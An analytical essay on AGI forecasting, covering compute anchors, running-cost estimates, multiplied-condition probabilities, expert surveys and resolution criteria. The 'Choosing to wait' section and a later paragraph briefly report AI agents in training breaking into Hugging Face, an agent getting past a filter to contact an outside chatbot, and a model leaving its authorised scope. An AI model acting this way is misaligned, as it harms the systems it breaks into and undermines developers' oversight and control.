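For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimated training compute by multiplying three numbers: the operations the model does per second of experience, the seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change improved the model (which she called the effective horizon length), and the number of such trials in training. Her central estimate for the first was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10¹⁵ trials. The total is then 10³¹ FLOP if feedback comes after one second, and 10³⁷ if it comes after 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that a customer-service model could learn from quick feedback, since it is soon clear whether a reply makes sense, but that a model learning long-term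 planning might need to wait years to see how a plan turned out.

To answer the second question, she extended three trends. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Combining her answers to the two questions gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

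Six years of data conflict with the second half. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), "effective compute", or actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a yearly gain of around 30 per cent. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, and she assumed slower progress than it had found because narrow benchmarks are easier to improve on. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

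The retrospective puts the required increase in training compute at about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That would take about 22 years, until 2042, if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years, until 2032, if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

None of this shows whether Cotra's anchors were right, because nobody has yet trained a model that everyone accepts as transformative. The retrospective finds that they fit how far AI seems to have come, but that is an impression. It also argues that a horizon of seconds is now ruled out, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds but aren't AGI. That doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is how soon a model gets feedback in training, and a model that gets quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks. If the real requirement is a million times higher than the retrospective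 supposes, 10.7-fold growth a year would take about six more years to reach it.

### Running cost

A developer trains a model once but pays for every hour it runs. The running cost doesn't matter under definitions of AGI that ignore price, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets a limit of $25 for doing as much as a person does in an hour. The paper estimates that the brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, while Cotra's estimate was about 10¹⁵.

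The cost of running a model depends on how much computation it needs. Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent (an invented price). A model that runs on 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Cotra supposed, needs ten chips and costs $20 an hour, which is less than an office worker in a rich country. A model that needs 10²⁰ costs $200,000 an hour and would be worth running only for problems like curing cancer.

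Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the first AGI cost $2,500 an hour, its price would reach $25 after about two years at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. If only chips got cheaper and software did not improve, the same drop would take more than eleven years. But most of the past savings came from making smaller models do what larger ones had done, and nobody knows how small a model can be and still be AGI.

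### Ten conditions multiplied together

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who was then an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10 and 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed at scale by 2043. They named ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

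| Condition, to be met by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
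| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They admitted that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if each of ten conditions is 90 per cent likely, the chance of meeting all ten is only 35 per cent. Their own result doesn't depend on any one number, though. If the first three conditions were certain, the chance of meeting the other seven would still be only about 10 per cent.

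The usual objection is that the conditions aren't independent. If ten conditions each have a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is 0.6 per cent if they are unrelated, but 60 per cent if a single cause decides them all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered this in advance by multiplying conditional probabilities, which give the right total however closely the conditions are connected. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world does today. They also thought the connections made some conditions less likely, because a country that saw a rival about to get AGI might start a war.

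The reply's mathematics is correct, but the estimates may still not fully account for the conditions they assume. The 16 per cent for running costs assumes that we already have algorithms for AGI and AIs that learn faster than people, and such AIs could work on making themselves cheaper to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected little help from AI here because chips are running into physical limits, but those limits are only a reason to doubt large gains in hardware, not in software.

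Treating the ten conditions as separate also ignores how success at one can make up for trouble at another. An efficient algorithm needs fewer chips, and a project that would have finished in 2033 can lose five years to a war and still meet the 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this by estimating the chance that an event delays AGI past 2043, rather than the chance that it happens. They put the chance of a severe depression at 10 per cent, for instance, and assumed that half of such depressions would cause that much delay. But the right fraction depends on how early AGI would otherwise have arrived, so anyone who assigns higher probabilities to the first few conditions should do the same for the last few.

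Developments since the paper was published cast doubt on some of its estimates. The paper's forecast was that chips would become at most about a hundred times more cost-efficient in 15 years. If the growth since 2023 continued for that long, they would become about 400 times more cost-efficient. Together with the fall in the cost of fixed performance, this is a good reason to raise the 16 per cent estimate, though three years of growth doesn't guarantee that the trend will last for fifteen. Chip production has also grown fast, which makes the fifth condition more likely to be met. How much more likely is unclear, because the paper's range for what AGI might need runs from 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion.

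The paper predicted that governments would act once machines could think and talk cheaply. So far the United States has chosen a voluntary accord, and the bills to ban superintelligence haven't become law. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped the growth in chip sales, but three and a half years out of twenty is weak evidence. If the risk of war is spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding such a war rises only from 70 per cent to about 75. Robots are still a condition only if the definition of AGI includes physical work. Without that condition, the paper's total would be 0.7 per cent.

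### The fission bomb and controlled fusion

The atomic bomb shows that a device can take years to build after its principle is known. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a few pounds of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their estimate was too low, but it showed that a bomb was practical. The main obstacle was then producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and the United States spent about $2 billion on it. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

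Physicists fused hydrogen nuclei in the laboratory in the 1930s, and two British physicists applied for a patent on a fusion reactor in 1946. Eighty years later, no fusion power station sells electricity. As physicists built larger and hotter machines, the hot gas kept escaping in ways they hadn't seen in smaller ones. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel capsule after putting in 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

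Physicists could estimate roughly how much material a fission bomb needed before they had the material, so the government knew what it was buying. Fusion researchers knew the temperature and pressure they needed but not how to maintain them. AI resembles both cases in some ways. If scaling up current methods is enough, the remaining work is mostly industrial, as with the bomb, though nobody has calculated how much scaling AGI would need. If something like Sutskever's missing principle is necessary, AGI could be more like fusion.

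The comparison is imperfect because the bomb was also a wartime priority, while fusion never had comparable funding for its size. AI developers do have such funding. The bomb project also required research as well as industrial work. In 1944 its scientists found that their simpler design wouldn't work with plutonium from reactors, and they took about a year to perfect a much harder one. Money and urgency can therefore help solve some research problems quickly, but we can't tell which ones from two cases.

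### Choosing to wait

In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It had the chips and money for that run but chose to wait. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

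In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

These pauses were short. OpenAI had released version 6.2 by late November, within two months of the date planned for 6.1. Two weeks is about 1 per cent of the 3.3 years in the example above. A pause may also delay AGI by less than its own length, because construction crews keep building data centres during it and the developer can start a larger run afterwards.

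Even a long pause by one company might not delay AGI much. If its closest rival is three months behind and keeps working, the first AGI arrives at most three months later than it would have. If every company that keeps its models private paused, the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could still continue. In cybersecurity, those models are only six to seven months behind the leaders, according to Epoch AI, though some of them may depend on copying the leaders. Waiting can therefore delay AGI for years only if nearly everyone who could build it decides to wait and keeps to that decision.

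## How much the definition moves a forecast

Two forecasters can agree about methods, chips and pauses and still give different years for AGI because they define it differently. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from surveys in which AI researchers gave dates decades apart for two events that sound almost the same.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

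One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are not forecasts of when employers would replace workers.

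| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Only some of the respondents answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

The figures for December 2024 come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey's organisers invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 per cent of whom replied, and published the results in September 2026. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from. The respondents also hadn't seen any of the models released in 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 forecast is older than its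 publication date suggests.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50 per cent in 2047. People often call that year the median forecast, but it isn't the middle of the researchers' own dates. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

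### Why the gap is illogical

If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then A can't be more likely than B to be met by a given date. For example, nobody can be more likely to have run a marathon by the age of 40 than to have run ten kilometres by then.

HLMI seems to entail FAOL, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks that make up any occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. If anything, HLMI should come later, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

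The researchers' answers were the other way round. In the 2023 survey, they gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance only by 2116, so its chance by 2047 was well below 50 per cent. Averaging didn't cause the problem, because if every respondent's curves satisfied the rule, the averages would too. Even if most respondents saw only one of the two questions, random differences between the groups can't plausibly explain gaps of 56 to 104 years in four surveys.

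Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they don't know what causes it. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That assumption could make HLMI look more likely, but probably not by enough to explain the result. Suppose respondents gave FAOL a 20 per cent chance by 2047, which is my guess from the published figures. If the assumption explained the whole result, they would give HLMI at most a 20 per cent chance without it. They gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance if there is no disruption, so they would have to put the chance of a major disruption by 2047 at 60 per cent or more.

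The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Another result from 2023 fits this explanation, because a concrete hard task again got a later date than "every task". Respondents expected it to take 27 years until AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years until HLMI. These answers don't strictly conflict, since no human worker had solved those problems either.

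In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. However, the jobs respondents expected to be automated last don't fit this explanation well. The most common categories were computing and mathematics, then science, healthcare, management and the arts. Healthcare includes physical work such as surgery and nursing, but construction, repair and farming were not in the top five.

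Respondents may also have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite instructions not to. Sarma and colleagues read it that way in their RAND report, where FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that report, so it is only weak evidence about how people read the question.

The RAND report also makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. Where it compares the two dates, it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The report notes elsewhere that this wording comes from an earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A later date for FAOL would make sense under that definition, because machines that can do all occupations can do most of them, but it doesn't make sense under the definition that Grace and her colleagues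 used.

The 69-year gap therefore shows that researchers' answers can shift by decades when the wording changes but the event stays nearly the same. It doesn't measure how much harder FAOL is than HLMI. Anyone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is picking one of two forecasts that can't both be right. A future survey could test the explanations by asking half of the HLMI group about specific occupations first.

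### Asking for a year or a probability

The surveys also asked for each forecast in two ways. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and named a year for each, such as the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that HLMI would arrive within each.

In 2023, respondents who named years estimated a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while those who gave probabilities estimated the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. Both groups used the same definition. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

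This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. But the form of the question doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys combined the two versions. Even the 2023 group that gave the later forecast expected a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The trend towards earlier dates is therefore more trustworthy than any particular date.

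The researchers also said how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, which is a modest reason to trust the HLMI figure more.

### One abbreviation, several thresholds

Even "HLMI" doesn't always mean the same thing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which most respondents were asked when machines would collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition sets a lower bar than "every task" and includes no condition on cost.

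It isn't clear whether the 2019 definition sets a higher or lower bar than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". Suppose every profession consists of 20 tasks, one of which is dealing with unforeseen problems, and machines can do everything except that. They would meet the 2019 definition, because they can do 95 per cent of all tasks, but not Müller and Bostrom's, because they can't do any profession from start to finish. Neither definition entails the other, so we can't deduce which date should come first.

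Raising the threshold above HLMI moves the date again. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within 30 years. So the typical respondent expected a gap of many years between HLMI and something close to Bostrom's superintelligence.

### One path of progress, three dates

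Different thresholds can produce different dates even if we know exactly how AI will develop. In an invented example, the best system in 2026 fails at 400 of 1,000 cognitive tasks, and the number it fails at halves every three years.

| Definition of AGI | Failures allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the tasks | Fewer than 500 | Already reached in 2026 |
| At least 90 per cent of the tasks | 100 | 2032 |
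| All the tasks but one | 1 | 2052 |

People who accept this path will say that AGI is already here, six years away or 26 years away, depending on which of these definitions they use. Each tenfold reduction in failures takes ten more years on this path. The choice between words like "most" and "virtually all" can therefore affect a forecast more than a fairly large change in the speed of progress. If failures halved every two years instead of three, the strictest definition would still not be met until 2043.

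As with the gap between AGI and superintelligence, the two later dates would be close together if a single weakness, such as poor long-term memory, caused all the failures.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts can also be about different stages of the same technology, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. Capability existence means that a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment means that the ability is part of widely used products or workflows. The onset of societal transformation is when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a large scale.

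In the example above, the system that can do 90 per cent of the tasks might exist in 2032, be part of ordinary office software in 2035 and show up in productivity statistics in 2045. The RAND report points out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast its effects.

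The length of the gaps between the stages is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity, since they first had to reorganise their work. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but using it only required opening a website. Its growth is therefore good evidence that deployment can be fast, but weak evidence about the speed of transformation. AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment.

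The stages don't have to come in this order either. AGI has to exist before anyone can deploy it, but weaker AI could transform the job market before AGI exists. AI can also affect the world before it is deployed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested. So a forecast of transformation isn't always a forecast of AGI plus a delay.

### Who is forecasting what

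The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate forecasts for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. In December 2025, it put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group has since moved toward earlier dates, with a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

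The other forecasts in the table include two from the forecasting website Metaculus and one from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Sarma and colleagues cite the statements by Amodei and LeCun.

| Forecaster | Made in | What is forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | 2027 to 2028 |
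| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained human | 2029 to 2031 (median answer) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The "first general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
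| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |

The two Metaculus forecasts show the effect of the definition most clearly, because they come from the same website in the same month. The forecast that uses the stricter definition is about four years later.

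Definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, however. HLMI seems at least as demanding as the milestone the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It should therefore come no earlier, but its forecast date is eight years earlier. Respondents may have compared HLMI with average workers rather than the best ones, in which case it could come earlier. Otherwise, the difference must come from who answered or how the question was asked.

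In the Cybernews poll, fewer people said that superintelligence already exists (5.9 per cent) than said the same of AGI (22.3 per cent), as logic requires. The poll defined superintelligence as far surpassing the best human experts in a wide range of fields. People who see both questions together may find it easier to keep their answers consistent.

### Disagreement under a single definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree a lot even when they use the same definition and have the same information. They trace this to different views on whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

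The question about the economy matters only for forecasts of deployment or transformation, but the other two affect the date of AGI itself. People who think scaling is enough tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think new ideas are needed give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

The polls support the conclusion. Everyone in the Cybernews poll saw the same definition during the same nine days, yet 22.3 per cent said AGI exists and 3.9 per cent said nobody can build it. About half thought building it would take a fundamental breakthrough. But the sample was small, and some of the disagreement may still be about the definition, because people can interpret "a wide range" of tasks differently.

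A more precise question also produced a wide spread of forecasts. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in the RAND report, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent. What counts as solving such a problem is fairly clear, although Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis shows that people could still argue about how much human guidance is allowed.

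However, people given the same definition may still answer different questions. If respondents can overlook the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", they can overlook parts of any definition. Some of the spread may also be noise. The average date for HLMI moves by 17 years depending on whether people give years or probabilities, so many probably don't have a firm date in mind. The RAND report is right that disagreement remains, but the spread of survey answers overstates how much people's settled beliefs about AI differ.

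Readers can separate the two kinds of disagreement when forecasts list their assumptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, while the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2042. Much of that difference comes from the definitions, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also account for deployment and the risk of events such as wars, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

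If we keep only the conditions that HLMI clearly shares, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for suitable algorithms (60 per cent) and running costs below a human wage (16 per cent) give roughly 10 per cent. HLMI would also need capable robots, which would lower the figure. The remaining gap, from about 10 per cent to 50, is a disagreement about facts, and most of it could come from the estimate for running costs. If they had put the chance of low enough running costs at 80 per cent instead of 16, the result would have been 48 per cent.

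## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

In the spring of 2026, forecasters on Metaculus estimated how full Italy's natural gas stores would be on 15 May. Their median was 54.7 per cent, and the official figure was 54.26. Anyone can check that forecast because the question specified a quantity, a date and a source. A forecast of AGI usually specifies only a date, so checking it also requires a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Forecasters have tried a list of tests, a vote among experts, and a milestone narrower than AGI.

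### A list of tests

The best-known list of criteria dates from January 2020, when Metaculus posted *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The original wording required one system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI". In August 2020 it added a harder question about the "first general AI system", with tests that at least some humans can pass. The prediction market site Manifold copied the criteria into its own question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

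| Question | Test | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Likely, but not shown under these rules |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training condition doubtful |
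| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and normal controls | No accepted demonstration |
| First general AI | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| First general AI | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
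| First general AI | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average met, minimum doubtful |
| First general AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt | Plausible, but not shown |

Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For instance, it must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, so four specialised programs simply bundled together would not qualify.

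The evidence on the Turing tests is mixed. IEEE Spectrum reports that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time. A two-hour test with a hostile judge is much harder. The judge could identify the machine by asking for something that commercial chatbots refuse to do.

A single odd test can keep a forecasting question open for years. In 2020, the SAT condition was a sensible precaution against memorised answers. But the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes more than nine SAT exams, and outsiders can't search that data to check. Taken literally, the rule could exclude a model that gets full marks on an exam written after it was trained.

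The 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge causes a different problem. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could work out what to do in each room, but those games are turn-based, and this one also requires well-timed jumps. Nobody seems to have published a suitable run with a general system, and a company that can advertise new mathematical proofs has little reason to try. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader cited this game and the word "unified" as reasons for betting "no".

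A test can also be faulty. In 2024, researchers checked a sample of the virology exam questions and found errors in 57 per cent of them, including wrong answers in the key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75 per cent and fail the whole list.

Both lists rely on people's judgement. Either question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim about weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" settled neither question, because he wasn't claiming that Astra met specific criteria such as building a model Ferrari.

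The forecasts have moved in both directions. The August 2025 figures come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Forecast made in | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
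| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

AI improved a great deal between August 2025 and July 2026, but the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months further away. Forecasters probably came to doubt that anyone would soon pass, or even run, the remaining tests. By October, after Astra's release, both dates were much closer. Larger swings have happened before. The Decoder once reported that the median for the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year.

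In October 2026, the forecasters also gave about a one-in-four chance that the date for weakly general AI would turn out to be 23 September 2026 or earlier. A past date can be correct because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly describes the successful system, even if the judges recognise it only later. But some of those forecasts may be out of date.

A system could also pass every test and still not be what most people mean by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 per cent chance on the market's creator declining to call the winning system AGI. The market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion, so the figure means little, but the worry is reasonable because none of the eight tests requires a system to remember events from a week earlier or finish a month-long job.

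### A vote of experts

A panel judging whether AGI exists can ignore a faulty virology question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with very good forecasting records) gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expect this, if it happens.

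The definition they have to apply requires a commercially available AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. "Commercially available" excludes a model that a company keeps to itself.

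The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it won't rise if people get better at their jobs. By contrast, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95 per cent of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet, so nobody can list all the tasks in advance.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

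It's easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. But a person who held all the median views would give only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, because 80 per cent of 50 per cent is 40. By the same calculation, the chance is 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. If it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. Removing the condition therefore makes the date about seven years later. (Combining medians from many people like this is only approximate.)

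A forecast date that assumes AGI will arrive can make a sceptic look like an optimist. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10 per cent chance this century but thinks it will probably come by 2040 if it comes at all. Ben gives it a 95 per cent chance, with a conditional median of 2045. Ana's date is earlier, but she gives AGI at most a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, while Ben gives it 47.5 per cent.

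A vote has its own weaknesses. The result depends on who is on the panel, as it would have with the expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, and few of today's members may still be on it by 2050. The panelists are also forecasting their colleagues' opinions, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will be slow to admit it should give a later year.

Readers can also confuse a share of votes with a probability. An earlier survey by the institute described three scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose the fastest. If everyone is sure that exactly 23 per cent will choose it, the chance that a majority will choose it is zero. The institute at first presented such answers as probabilities, but changed the wording of its report after critics objected.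 *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objects to the choice of scenarios, because even the slowest described something close to AGI. The AGI question avoids both problems because the panel either agrees or doesn't.

### A narrower milestone

In the same survey, the panel also made a forecast that could be tested within weeks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. We could therefore see before the survey had closed that the forecast was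 probably too low, whereas a similar check on the 2050 forecast won't be possible for decades.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of them. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

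The Automated Coder is much narrower than AGI but still hard to observe. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to judge which option it would prefer. The group therefore needs a measurable proxy for the milestone, and it first used METR's time horizons.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI had progressed faster than he expected. He now thought that horizons doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5. But he also cut the 80 per cent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

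To estimate how much each change matters, suppose for simplicity that the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 24 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change we make first. The group's model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, partly because it allows the doubling to speed up. But lowering the requirement can alone account for roughly a quarter to a third of a revision like this.

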